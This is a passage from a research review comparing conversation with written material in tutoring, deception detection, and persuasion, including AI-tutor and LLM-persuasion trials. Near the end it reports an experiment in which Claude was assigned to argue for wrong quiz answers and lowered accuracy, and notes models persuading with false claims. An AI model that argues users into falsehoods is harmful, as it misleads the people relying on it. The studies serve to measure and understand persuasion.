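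A recording of a conversation can therefore teach much of what the conversation itself does, even though the tutor is responding to somebody else's confusion. But the watchers were also active, since they could pause and replay the video and had to agree on written answers with a partner. Other researchers found that people watching alone also learn more from dialogues than from lectures, but VanLehn and colleagues describe conflicting results on whether solo watchers learn as much as the tutored student. They also describe an experiment in which students learned more from a recorded lecture with probing questions inserted than from live computer tutoring, so the questions may matter more than who asks them.

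This is encouraging for people who judge claims from transcripts, though people who watch recorded interrogations or read finished debates also have to work out who is telling the truth.

### AI tutors against written help

Modern language models can respond to almost anything a student types, which the computer tutors in the physics experiments could not. Few trials compare these models with written material covering the same content. In the closest match, *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) taught 400 adults to write equations for fencing problems. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation, and a second also saw a standard explanation. A third group got the standard explanation and, if they had made a mistake, a few sentences about it from a language model. The fourth group had a conversation with a language model that was given the standard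 explanation and used questions to lead them to the answer.

In one problem, a yard needs 500 feet of fencing, and one side has a ten-foot gate that needs no fence. A participant left out that entire side and wrote x + 2y = 500. When the tutor asked whether the gate took up the whole side or just ten feet of it, the participant corrected the equation to 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. The tutor brought people to the right equation in this way after 64% of their errors.

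On a test of the skills they had practised, people in the conversation group scored nine percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher than people who read explanations, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The conversation group did no better on two questions that went beyond those skills, and spent almost twice as long learning. The comments on individual mistakes made no detectable difference to learning, perhaps because readers had already received a full explanation. In this experiment, tailoring a written explanation to a person's error helped less than making the person correct it.

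*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a larger immediate effect in a trial of 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When a pupil answered a maths question wrongly, they received either a prewritten hint about that mistake or a typed conversation with a tutor. The tutor was either a human or an AI whose messages a human checked. Each pupil then tried the same question again.

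| | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised AI tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct on first question of the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

On the second attempt, pupils who had conversations did better than those who got hints by more than 25 percentage points. When pupils had to solve a new problem by themselves, the gap was only 4.5 points for human tutors and 10 for the AI tutor. Some of the first gap probably came from tutors steering pupils to the answer. The conversations could also cover far more than the hints did, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of interaction.

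Other trials also found that students can do well with help without learning more. In *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025), students on a course about mathematical proof averaged 99.6% on homework with an AI tutor and 96.6% without it, but their exam scores did not differ. Asher and colleagues describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised maths with an AI tutor that gave hints instead of answers. These students learned no more than those who practised with a textbook and notes.

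Many students also ignore a tutor that waits for them to ask. Asher and colleagues cite a two-year trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education charity Khan Academy, in 18 middle schools. The typical student used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made errors, and test scores rose by less than a tenth of a standard deviation a year, about the same gain as from Khan Academy's exercises without AI.

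The largest of the recent trials, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), tested an hour of tutoring for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, in a study of 2,383 students. Typed tutoring by AI systems raised scores by as much as video calls with human tutors, and by about six percentage points more than no tutoring. But the students without tutoring spent the hour watching unrelated videos, so the trial doesn't show whether conversation helped more than an hour of good written material would have.

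### Feeling informed and being informed

People's sense of what they have learned is a poor guide to these differences. In the fencing experiment, the conversation group's advantage in how well prepared they felt (0.52 standard deviations) was about twice their advantage in scores on the practised skills. People who received any kind of explanation also found the feedback more helpful than people who saw only the correct equation, but their scores were not reliably higher.

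In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured attitudes as well as knowledge. They gave 43 people five arguments for recycling or for public transport, each with a supporting fact, in an essay, a chatbot conversation or a text-based game. Afterwards, 79% of the chatbot users said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29% of the essay readers and 14% of the players. On a five-question quiz the next day, the chatbot users averaged 2.93 correct answers, the players 2.60 and the essay readers 2.07. With about 14 people in each group, only the change in importance was statistically significant, so it is unclear whether the chatbot taught people more than the essay or the game did.

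Even clearly higher scores on that quiz would have shown only that people remembered what the chatbot told them. It told them, for example, that commuters save more than $10,000 a year by giving up driving. Anyone who remembered that figure got the mark, whether or not it was accurate.

All of this research has the same limit. Because the tutors are honest, it shows only how well people take in true claims. The tutors' techniques could also teach false ones. Why2-Atlas taught students that the car pushes back on the truck by first asking whether the car could dent the truck. A dishonest tutor could ask which vehicle is heavier and which ends up more badly crushed. The student would get both answers right and conclude, wrongly, that the truck pushes harder.

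## Choosing the questions: interrogation and interviews

Unlike a tutor, a suspect or job candidate may have a strong reason to mislead the person asking the questions. An interviewer can choose what to ask, which a reader can't, but whether this helps the interviewer find the truth depends heavily on the questions.

Without questions, people are poor at spotting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 reports in which 24,483 people, without special training or equipment, judged whether strangers were lying. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They believed 61% of true statements and 53% of false ones.

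Researchers call this general readiness to believe people "truth bias". It may be stronger in daily life than in these figures, because an experiment forces people to consider whether a statement is true, and outside the laboratory they often don't. Professional experience seems to make people more suspicious without making them more accurate. Bond and DePaulo found no difference in accuracy when police officers, judges and other professionals assessed the same statements as people without such experience.

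One reason is that liars give few clues. *Interrogating to detect deception and truth* (Hartwig, 2005) describes a review of 158 possible signs of lying, which found that few were connected with lying and none was a strong guide. Judges do seem to look for at least some of the right signs. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* finds that the behaviour that makes people look deceptive overlaps substantially with the behaviour that accompanies real lies.

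A speaker's words are more useful than the speaker's appearance for judging whether the speaker is lying. In Bond and DePaulo's review, people who watched silent video were right 50.5% of the time, and those who could hear the speaker were right 53% to 54% of the time. Even people who only read a transcript did better than those who watched silent video. It therefore seems reasonable to expect judges to do better when they can ask the speaker to say more.

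### The probing effect

*The Effect of Probing on Deceivers and Truthtellers* (Buller, Comstock and colleagues, 1989) studied probing in 148 short interviews. Each speaker had filled in a true-or-false personality questionnaire, and the researchers told some speakers to report their answers honestly and others to lie about all of them. For the first minute, the interviewer asked only for the answers. Half of the interviewers then probed, asking why the speaker had given each answer and following up until they understood the reason.

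Probing did not help the interviewers tell liars from honest speakers. Those who probed rated speakers as more honest, with an average score of 11.25 compared with 10.19 from those who did not, and this difference did not depend on whether the speaker was lying. When the researchers later revealed that some speakers might have lied and asked for a verdict on each one, probing made no detectable difference.

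The interviewers had some excuse, because until the end they had no reason to suspect lies, and they were questioning strangers about attitudes they could not check. The two groups had also heard very different amounts, because once probing began, probed speakers talked for seven to nine seconds out of every 15, while the others talked for about one. The higher honesty scores might therefore have come from hearing a fuller answer, whether or not a question prompted it.

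In *Behavioral Adaptation, Confidence, and Heuristic-Based Explanations of the Probing Effect* (2001), Levine and McCornack removed that difference. They filmed students defending their answers to an attitude questionnaire, after changing some of the answers so that the students had to defend views they did not hold. Partway through, an interviewer asked each student to say a little more about their reasons. The researchers chose eight interviews, half of them lies, and edited the soundtrack to make four versions. The interviewer's question was neutral in one version, friendly in another and openly disbelieving in a third ("I don't think you really circled that"). In the fourth, they cut the question and joined the two halves of the answer.

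Each of 337 viewers watched one version. The students' words and manner were the same in all four versions, but viewers who heard an interviewer question the students found them more honest. Levine and McCornack call this the probing effect.

The experiment counts against the explanation many researchers had favoured, that speakers notice the interviewer's suspicion and adjust their behaviour to look honest. The students on the tapes could not have adjusted to questions that the researchers added or removed afterwards. Levine and McCornack also point out that most of the changes that followed probing in earlier studies, such as more pauses and slips of the tongue, usually make people look dishonest. The results also did not fit a second explanation, that extra information makes judges more confident and confident judges are more trusting.

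Their remaining suggestion is that people use a mental shortcut and believe someone more because they have been questioned. Of two further experiments, one supported this idea and the other gave ambiguous results. The shortcut would be sensible if questions usually exposed liars. It also affects people who take no part in the conversation, so a judge who reads a transcript full of questions may trust the speaker more than the answers justify.

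Taking part in a conversation also seems to increase trust. In the experiments that Bond and DePaulo reviewed, people who had talked to a speaker believed that speaker more often than onlookers did, but were not detectably better or worse at telling truth from lies. Across the wider set of studies, participants accepted about 65% of all statements and were right 52% of the time, while onlookers accepted about 56% and were right 54% of the time. If half of the statements were true, participants accepted about 68% of truths and 63% of lies, compared with 60% and 51% for onlookers. These estimates are rough because the averages come from different studies, but they suggest that conversation raises belief in lies more than belief in truths.

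In a study by Hartwig, experienced police officers were no more accurate when they chose the questions than when they watched a colleague's interrogation. The 30 Swedish officers had served for an average of almost 22 years. Each read a case file, then questioned a student who either had or had not taken part in a mock drug deal, using whatever approach they chose. They also watched a recording of a colleague's interrogation. They were right 56.7% of the time in both roles, which was not reliably better than guessing.

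### How conversation can help a liar

Buller and Burgoon's interpersonal deception theory holds that deception works differently in conversation, partly because liars can use the other person's reactions. In *Does Participation Affect Deception Success?* (2001), Burgoon, Buller and Floyd propose several ways conversation could help a liar. Talking together creates rapport, and people more readily believe someone they feel connected to. The listener's face and comments reveal any doubts, so the liar can repair a weak story while telling it. The listener may even fill a gap in the story with a plausible explanation. Conversation also takes attention that the listener could otherwise spend examining what the speaker says.

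The researchers recruited 64 students and paired half of them with a friend and the rest with a stranger. One person in each pair talked about four topics, such as a recent mistake or their worst job. The speaker told the truth about two of the topics and could lie outright, leave things out or be evasive about the other two. Half of the pairs discussed each topic together, and in the other half the speaker talked without interruption. The listeners did not know about the deception and were told to keep things running smoothly.

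Liars' clearest advantage was how good their answers sounded. Listeners rated the answers from 1 to 7 on qualities such as clarity, completeness and fluency.

| | Truthful answers | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 5.27 | 5.26 |
| Uninterrupted speech | 5.03 | 4.57 |

Deceptive answers sounded worse than truthful ones when people spoke without interruption. This difference disappeared in conversation, which removed a clue that listeners might have used to detect deception.

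The evidence that listeners were fooled more often is weaker. Burgoon and colleagues measured the gap between the listener's and the speaker's ratings of how truthful an answer was, on a scale from 0 to 10. The gap averaged 1.4 to 2.5 points for truthful answers and 4.6 to 6.0 for deceptive ones. They conclude that listeners judged deception less accurately in conversation, especially early on, but the test behind this conclusion was not statistically significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.077). They also predicted that listeners would become less accurate as a deceptive conversation went on, but did not find this.

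The lies may have differed too. Speakers in conversation reported a smaller difference in honesty between their truthful and deceptive answers, although this could have been chance. A trusting listener's rating will be more accurate for a half-truth than for a complete invention, so this difference could have hidden some of the harm conversation did. The experiment is good evidence that conversation can make a lie sound better. It provides little evidence about interrogators, who know the person in front of them may be lying and don't have to keep the talk pleasant.

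### When questions make good evidence worse

Interviews can mislead even when nobody is trying to deceive. In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (2013), Dana, Dawes and Peterson asked students to predict two other students' grades for a coming term. The predictors had useful background information about both, including their past grades. They also interviewed one of the two and could ask whatever they liked. Their predictions were less accurate for the student they had interviewed.

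Some of the interviewees secretly used a random system to answer, yet their interviewers formed impressions just as confidently as interviewers who got real replies. Dana and colleagues suggest that people can build a coherent picture of someone from almost any set of answers, and that this picture draws attention away from better evidence such as past grades. In another of their experiments, people said they would rather have a random interview than no interview.

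The interviewers already had a good basis for their predictions, and the conversation made them rely on it less, which is a different problem from truth bias. A patient who has read reliable figures about an operation could likewise rely on them less after a long, friendly talk with the surgeon.

Cross-examination in court also risks changing what the witness says. A lawyer cross-examines the other side's witness to weaken the testimony, often with leading questions that suggest their own answer. Zajac and Hayne (2003), in *I Don't Think That's What Really Happened*, tested this style of questioning on five- and six-year-olds who had taken part in a staged event. The children first answered ordinary questions about the event. An interviewer later challenged their answers and pressed them to change their minds. Many did, whether their first answer had been right or wrong. Children who had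 been accurate became much less so, and those who had been inaccurate did not improve.

Young children are especially easy to sway, but Valentine and Maras found in 2011 that cross-examination also made adults' accounts of a filmed event less accurate. These experiments measured witnesses' answers, not jury verdicts, and a jury might discount an answer given under pressure. They also used honest witnesses, so they cannot show how often cross-examination exposes a liar. They do show that when a questioner pushes an honest speaker to change their story, the change is weak evidence that the original story was wrong.

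### Holding evidence back

Police interviewers often know something about a case before they start, such as where a witness saw the suspect's car. Hartwig and colleagues developed a method called strategic use of evidence, which depends on when the interviewer reveals such facts:

1. Before the interview, the interviewer picks out the facts in the case file that could incriminate the suspect and plans questions about them.
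2. The interviewer asks for a free account of the day and mentions none of the evidence.
3. The interviewer asks specific questions that touch on the evidence without revealing it. If a witness saw the suspect's car near the crime, the questions might be whether the suspect owns a car, what it looks like, whether the suspect used it that day and where it went.
4. Only then does the interviewer reveal the evidence, and compare it with what the suspect has said.

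Guilty suspects do not know which facts the police have, and admitting they were near the crime could give the police something new, so many leave it out or deny it. Innocent suspects who were there tend to think they have nothing to hide, so they mention it. If the interviewer begins by revealing the evidence, as many police interrogators do, a guilty suspect can make up an innocent story that fits it. An interviewer who withholds the evidence keeps a liar from knowing which answer is safe, as the judge does by hiding the coin toss in the proof about graphs.

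In one of Hartwig's experiments, students either stole money from a briefcase in a shop or did a harmless task that also involved visiting the shop and touching the briefcase. Witness reports and fingerprints therefore pointed equally to the guilty and the innocent, who could be told apart only by their accounts. Other students watched recordings of the interrogations. They were right 61.7% of the time when the interrogator revealed the evidence at the end, and 42.9% when the interrogator revealed it at the start.

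In *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, Hartwig, Granhag and Strömwall (2006) then taught the method to half of a group of 82 police trainees in about three hours. The other half had no training and could question suspects however they liked. Each trainee questioned one mock suspect from a similar theft and decided whether that person was lying. The table compares the trainees' results, including the acceptance rates that Hartwig reports, with the averages for people who judge without special training or aids.

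| | Accepted truthful speakers | Accepted liars | Truth advantage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average in Bond and DePaulo's review | 61% | 53% | 8 points | 54% |
| Untrained trainees | 57% | 45% | 12 points | 56.1% |
| Trained trainees | 85% | 14% | 71 points | 85.4% |

The trained group believed more of the innocent suspects and fewer of the guilty ones, so greater suspicion of everyone cannot explain the improvement. Liars contradicted the evidence more often when a trained interviewer questioned them, while honest suspects' statements were equally consistent with the evidence whether or not the interviewer was trained.

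Training taught the interviewers both how to question suspects and what to look for in the answers. The experiment with recordings suggests that the questioning matters by itself, because untrained viewers still did better when the interrogator revealed the evidence late. But these viewers were far less accurate than the trained interviewers, so knowing what to look for, or asking better questions about the evidence, probably matters too.

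With only 41 interviewers in each group, the size of the improvement is uncertain, and later training experiments have not always found one as large. The first step in the explanation has broader support. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021), which updates an earlier analysis by Hartwig and colleagues, finds that guilty suspects contradict the evidence more when interviewers reveal it late. This result concerns what suspects say, though, not how often interviewers reach the right verdict. *Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews* adds that interviewers can also reveal evidence one piece at a time, giving the suspect a chance to address each piece before hearing about it.

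The method requires the judge to hold relevant evidence that the speaker does not know about. This is common in police work but harder to arrange when the speaker is an expert, human or AI, who has read everything the judge has read.

### Near-perfect interrogators

The highest accuracy in this research comes from experienced interrogators who were free to seek confessions. In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information*, Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014) had an expert interview 33 people who had played a trivia game for cash. During the game, another player secretly working for the researchers had offered each of them a chance to cheat. The expert correctly judged whether each of the 33 had cheated. Five other experts then conducted 89 interviews and were right about cheating in 97.8% of them.

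The first result is less impressive than it looks because only 12% of the players in that experiment cheated, according to Medical Xpress' *Experts close to perfect in determining truth in interrogations* (2014). Somebody who believed every denial would have been right about 88% of the time. The 136 students who watched the tapes averaged 79.1% accuracy, well above the usual 54%. But if the tapes contained the same share of cheaters, the students would have done better by believing everyone.

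The second experiment is much stronger evidence, because 44.9% of the players cheated, so a judge who believed everyone would have been right only about 55% of the time. Five American federal agents with long experience of interrogation conducted the interviews, which lasted three to 17 minutes. Another 34 students watched a random sample of 36 interviews and were right 93.6% of the time. As with the tutoring videos, people who only watched could benefit from someone else's questions.

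The researchers used only six experts in all and chose them for their skill, so the results don't show what an ordinary interviewer can do. Confessions also made the work easier, because a viewer doesn't need to detect a lie if a cheater confesses on tape. Getting a confession takes skill, but it is a different skill from judging a denial, and it depends on the speaker's willingness to give in. The stakes were also far lower than in a criminal case, where a guilty person has much more reason to hold out.

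Levine, Shulman and colleagues (2013) separated these effects more carefully. They gave 104 people a similar chance to cheat and interviewed each with one of four sets of questions: accusatory questions, non-accusatory questions, bait questions, which hint that incriminating evidence may exist, or questions in which the interviewer falsely claimed to have evidence. Another 157 people watched the tapes and judged who was honest. They were 72% accurate overall, but only 70% without the confessions and 62% after a further adjustment for the mix of cheaters and honest players.

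The type of question made little difference to how accurately viewers judged the interviews, but confessions were far more common with false evidence (80%) than with non-accusatory questions (20%). Nobody in the experiment confessed falsely, but it would be risky to assume the same of police stations, where suspects may be frightened or exhausted. A judge needs some independent way of checking that a confession is true before counting it as a success. Hartwig describes research that favours information-gathering interviews because they may reduce the risk of false confessions.

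### Questions whose answers can be checked

The studies in which questioning worked differ from those in which it failed more in whether the interviewer could check the replies than in how much the interviewer asked. When an interviewer asks "Why did you answer it that way?", only the speaker can vouch for the reply. A liar can usually answer as smoothly as an honest person, leaving the judge feeling that the speaker has passed a test. If the interviewer instead asks "Where did you drive that day?", the reply can be compared with a sighting of the car.

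*Active Deception Detection* (2014) reviews the research and similarly finds that merely talking to someone or asking questions gives about the same accuracy as watching them, while approaches that use evidence or encourage an honest admission can do much better. It also recommends paying attention to context, since a judge who knows how something normally works is more likely to notice when an account of it makes no sense.

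Most of the questions in the Pashkov session are of the first kind. Asking for the opening and closing characters of the story was a better idea, because the judge, not the expert, chose which passage to see.

A judge who starts with no evidence can still ask for details that can be checked later, such as names, times and documents, though this often means delaying the verdict. Levine reports that, outside the laboratory, people rarely catch a lie by watching the speaker tell it. They usually find out afterwards, when the liar confesses or evidence contradicts the story.

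## Adapting the argument to the listener: conversation against written persuasion

A persuader can use conversation much as a tutor does, by finding out what the listener thinks and responding to it. Most persuasion experiments measure only how far people move towards the speaker's position, not whether they become more accurate. These experiments can still be used to compare conversation with text, and estimates range from conversation moving people about 50% further to no further at all.

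### Nine minutes of conversation against 200 words

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, and most then talked to a model that argued for it. Others read a 200-word message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. A control group had a conversation that wasn't meant to persuade them on the issue.

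GPT-4o's written message moved readers 6.1 points more than the control group, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points more than the message did. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.60. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the gains from conversation as 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5, although 2.94 is 48% of 6.1.

More than 2,400 people read the messages, and the gaps are much too large to be due to chance. But they don't isolate the effect of interaction, because the conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, while most people can read 200 words in about a minute. A longer message might have narrowed the gaps.

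The gap had also nearly closed a month later, when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people from the GPT-4o comparison again. Among those who answered both times, the conversation's effect had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, and the message's from 6.1 to 3.0. Both effects were still detectable, but the advantage of conversation had shrunk from about 2.8 points to 0.2. The message's remaining effect has a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way, so conversation may have kept a small advantage.

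### Facts, tailoring and the exchange itself

To find out what made the conversations persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models one of eight sets of instructions. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions that led a model to make more checkable claims, whether true or false, also tended to make it more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim.

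One set of instructions described deep canvassing, a technique from door-to-door campaigning in which the canvasser draws out a person's views and listens before offering any arguments. In the first experiment, this technique got people to send more messages, an average of 7.9 compared with 6.8 for models told to supply facts (counting only conversations in which the model had no background information about the person). Yet it persuaded people less than the plain instruction to be persuasive, so more back-and-forth does not by itself make a conversation more persuasive.

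Background information about the listener increased persuasion by an average of only 0.43 points. In some conversations, the researchers gave the model the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it. In the later experiments, they also used details such as age and party to train models or to select their replies. A model without this information could still respond to whatever the person typed, so the figure doesn't measure the benefit of replying to the listener.

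The number of claims probably doesn't explain the conversation's whole advantage either. At 0.3 points per claim, a conversation would need about ten more claims than the written message to gain its 2.94-point advantage, but the average conversation across the three experiments contained only 5.6. That rate comes from comparing instructions, though, and might not apply when comparing a conversation with a text.

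Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a system that adapted its argument at every turn. It generated at least 12 replies, and a second model picked the one most likely to change the person's mind, given the conversation so far. With openly available models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points but added only about one claim. Fitting the reply to the conversation may therefore help, although the chosen replies may simply have been better arguments for anyone. With the commercial models, which were already more persuasive, the gain was only about 0.6 points.

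### When the text makes the same case

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, expected conversation to be more persuasive than a message but found no clear evidence that it was. They ran one American experiment with 1,862 people on immigration and another with 1,819 people on teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against the participants' existing opinions in one of four ways:

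- a generic message;
- a message tailored to the person's background;
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case directly;
- a six-turn motivational interview, which borrows a counselling method for helping people find their own reasons to change.

The two kinds of message and the direct conversation had similar effects, roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The motivational interview was often the least persuasive, and on immigration it had no detectable effect. The researchers had told GPT-4 not to introduce new arguments in these interviews, so the result fits the evidence that much of the persuasion comes from facts.

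The messages and conversations in these experiments were more alike than those in the British ones. Argyle and colleagues had a language model summarise, in one sentence, the main argument that each person received, and the summaries were much the same for both. The conversations also lasted no more than a few minutes.

The American and British results conflict less than they seem to. If conversation had been 50% more persuasive than Argyle and colleagues' single messages, it would have added between 1.3 and 2 points. Their experiments could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points, so they could have missed a 50% advantage. But the single messages did better than the conversations in some comparisons, so the results give no sign of an undetected advantage.

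In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, a study conducted in Hebrew, Havin and Kleinman (2025) found an even smaller difference. They asked 200 people five yes-or-no policy questions, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat. Participants then either discussed the questions on Telegram, with another person or a GPT-4 bot, or read a paragraph about each one. The 50 people who talked to the bot changed 48 of their 250 answers (19.2%), and the 50 who read its paragraphs changed 46 (18.4%).

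A study of this size could easily miss a modest difference. It also counted every changed answer, including any that moved away from the partner's view, so it measured persuasion only roughly. People became more confident after talking to the bot, while those who read its paragraphs showed no reliable increase, but the change in confidence did not clearly differ between the two groups.

*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest match in content between conversation and written text. Prebunking means refuting a false claim before people meet it in full. Shortly before the 2024 American presidential election, the researchers gave registered voters AI-written material about rumours such as the claim that non-citizens' votes could decide the result in Arizona. Some voters read an article and others talked with a chatbot, but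 both formats contained the same main information.

The article and the chatbot reduced belief in the rumours by comparable amounts, both immediately and in a follow-up after the election. Before the election, the chatbot seemed to increase trust in elections somewhat more than the article did. That difference is uncertain because only about a tenth of the 5,432 participants were in the article groups, and some of those read control material on other topics. The researchers chose this split to measure the chatbot's effect precisely, knowing it would let them detect only a large difference between the formats.

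### Leaflets and chatbots in health care

Two trials compared chatbots with texts of several hundred words. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, studied 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened for bowel cancer. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, studied 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the UK. These parents either had children who were not vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical and other cancers, or were unsure whether their children had been vaccinated.

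Both trials required people to spend at least three minutes with the text or chatbot. The table shows how much the text and the chatbot each increased people's stated intention to have a stool test or vaccinate their child, compared with a control group that received no health message.

| Trial | What people received | Length in words | Gain in intention (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer | Leaflet by experts | 642 | 0.35 |
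| Bowel cancer | AI message tailored to the reader | About 642 | 0.60 |
| Bowel cancer | AI chatbot | 1,226 on average | 0.64 |
| HPV vaccine | Government leaflet | 589 to 680 | 0.53 |
| HPV vaccine | AI chatbot, usual style | 821 on average | 0.48 |
| HPV vaccine | AI chatbot, short replies | 373 on average | 0.33 |

In the bowel cancer trial, the chatbot beat the experts' leaflet, but so did the tailored AI message. If the researchers had compared the chatbot only with the leaflet, they might have credited the conversation with an improvement that a written message could also produce. People spent an average of three minutes longer with the chatbot than with the AI message, and the small difference between the effects of the two could easily be due to chance. For colonoscopy, a more invasive test, the AI message did slightly better than the chatbot, which could also be due to chance.

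These results don't prove that the two formats are equally persuasive. The researchers stopped recruiting before they reached their target of 1,096 people. On their 100-point scale, the chatbot's effect on stool-test intentions could plausibly have been anywhere from about three points worse than the AI message's to five points better. An advantage like the one Hackenburg and colleagues found would fall well within that range.

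In the vaccine trial, the chatbots had access to each parent's main reason for not vaccinating but did no better than the government leaflets. The one with short replies sent fewer than half as many words as the other chatbot and had the smallest effect, though the differences between the leaflets and the two chatbots may be due to chance.

After 45 days, only the leaflets still had a detectable effect on intentions, of 0.17 standard deviations. This is only weak evidence that the effects of leaflets last longer, because more people had dropped out of the chatbot groups, but there was no evidence that the effects of chatbots last longer. Neither the leaflets nor the chatbots detectably increased the number of parents who reported vaccinating their child.

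An earlier American trial had reached the opposite conclusion. As Sehgal and colleagues describe it, a GPT-4 chatbot increased parents' intentions to vaccinate more than a brochure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did. But the parents spent much longer with the chatbot than with the brochure, and the researchers measured intentions only in the same session.

### Conspiracy theories and particular reasons

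Much of the interest in AI persuasion began with a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and a chatbot then tried to talk them out of it. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later. The control group chatted about an unrelated subject, so the experiment couldn't show whether a written rebuttal would have worked as well.

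In later research on conspiracy theories about unfolding events, dialogue reduced belief more than a static fact sheet did, by 0.38 standard deviations in the first version of the work. This is possibly because a chatbot can address a person's particular reasons for believing, such as an odd detail in a video, which a fact sheet may leave out. But a dialogue may also give people more facts in total.

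In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand varied the features of these dialogues to see which mattered. The effect largely disappeared when the chatbot had to argue without facts and evidence, so friendly attention was not enough to change people's minds. This fits the British results on political opinions. It doesn't show whether the same facts would have persuaded people without a dialogue.

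### Why the results differ

The strength of the comparison text best explains the split. Conversation clearly beat a 200-word message and a brochure that people spent much less time on. It had no clear advantage over the vaccine leaflets, the tailored message about bowel cancer screening, the article with the same information about election rumours, or the political messages with the same main arguments. The bowel cancer chatbot and the tailored message both increased stool-test intentions more than the experts' leaflet, even though the leaflet was about as long as the tailored message. Length and reading time are therefore not enough for a text to match conversation. In the physics experiments, tutoring similarly beat a poorly matched text but not a well-matched one.

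This explanation relies on comparing experiments that also differed in their topics, models and measures. Sample size also accounts for some of the disagreement, and some of the studies that found no difference may have been too small to detect one. Hackenburg and colleagues could easily detect a three-point advantage, but the bowel cancer trial had about 220 people in each group, too few to detect an advantage of that size.

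The fact sheets on conspiracy theories suggest that conversation may still have an advantage when listeners have particular objections that a general text is unlikely to answer. The vaccine trial counts somewhat against this, since its chatbots had each parent's main objection and still did no better than a leaflet. But the common worries about a vaccine are well known, so a leaflet can answer them in advance. It is harder for a fact sheet to anticipate the many reasons people have for believing a conspiracy theory.

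A stricter test would give some people a record of somebody else's conversation, as the tutoring experiments did. If they changed their views less than people who had their own conversation, the difference would have to come from something the record lacks, such as replies to their own objections or the experience of taking part.

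## Whether conversation favours true claims over false ones

In a few persuasion experiments, the same kind of speaker argued for the truth in some conversations and for a falsehood in others. False claims were often about as persuasive as true ones. True claims had their clearest advantage when the listener was already confident of the right answer.

### A quiz with paid persuaders

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, 2025) first reported a quiz experiment that *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes more fully. In the experiment, 888 people answered ten two-option questions. Some questions were trivia, and some were forecasts, such as whether it would rain in Phoenix on a given day. Others included an invented option, such as whether Neil or Lassie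 Armstrong was the first person to land on the moon.

Of these people, 180 took the quiz alone. The rest chatted about each question with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI system made by Anthropic. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. Quiz takers knew their partner's input might not be helpful.

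| Quiz takers' accuracy | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| With a human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| With Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Alone | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it was truthful and lowered it by 15.1 points when it was deceptive. Human persuaders raised accuracy by 7.8 points when they were truthful and lowered it by the same amount when they were deceptive.

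Claude's acceptance rates were 0.824 for true claims and 1 − 0.551 = 0.449 for false ones. With *p* again as the share of cases in which the expert is right,

accuracy = 0.824*p* + 0.551(1 − *p*)

When Claude is right half the time, accuracy after the conversations is 68.8%, slightly worse than the 70.2% that people scored alone, though a gap this small could be chance. For the conversations to help, Claude had to be right more than about 55% of the time (15.1 / (12.2 + 15.1)). If it were right nine times in ten, accuracy would be 79.7%, which is much better than answering alone but worse than the 90% that people would get by believing everything Claude said. People would probably trust an adviser with that record more than one that was wrong half the time, so the acceptance rates would change too.

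Without a persuader, people chose the right answer 70.2% of the time and the wrong one 29.8%, a gap of 40.4 points. Claude's truth advantage was 37.5 points, slightly smaller than that gap. The conversations made people more likely to choose whatever Claude recommended, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The same numbers look more favourable when compared with how many answers each persuader could change. People who took the quiz alone gave few wrong answers, so the truthful Claude had fewer answers to correct than the deceptive Claude had to spoil. On balance, the truthful Claude corrected about 41% of the wrong answers, while the deceptive Claude spoiled about 22% of the right ones. The truth may have been easier to argue for, or people may have been less sure of their wrong answers.

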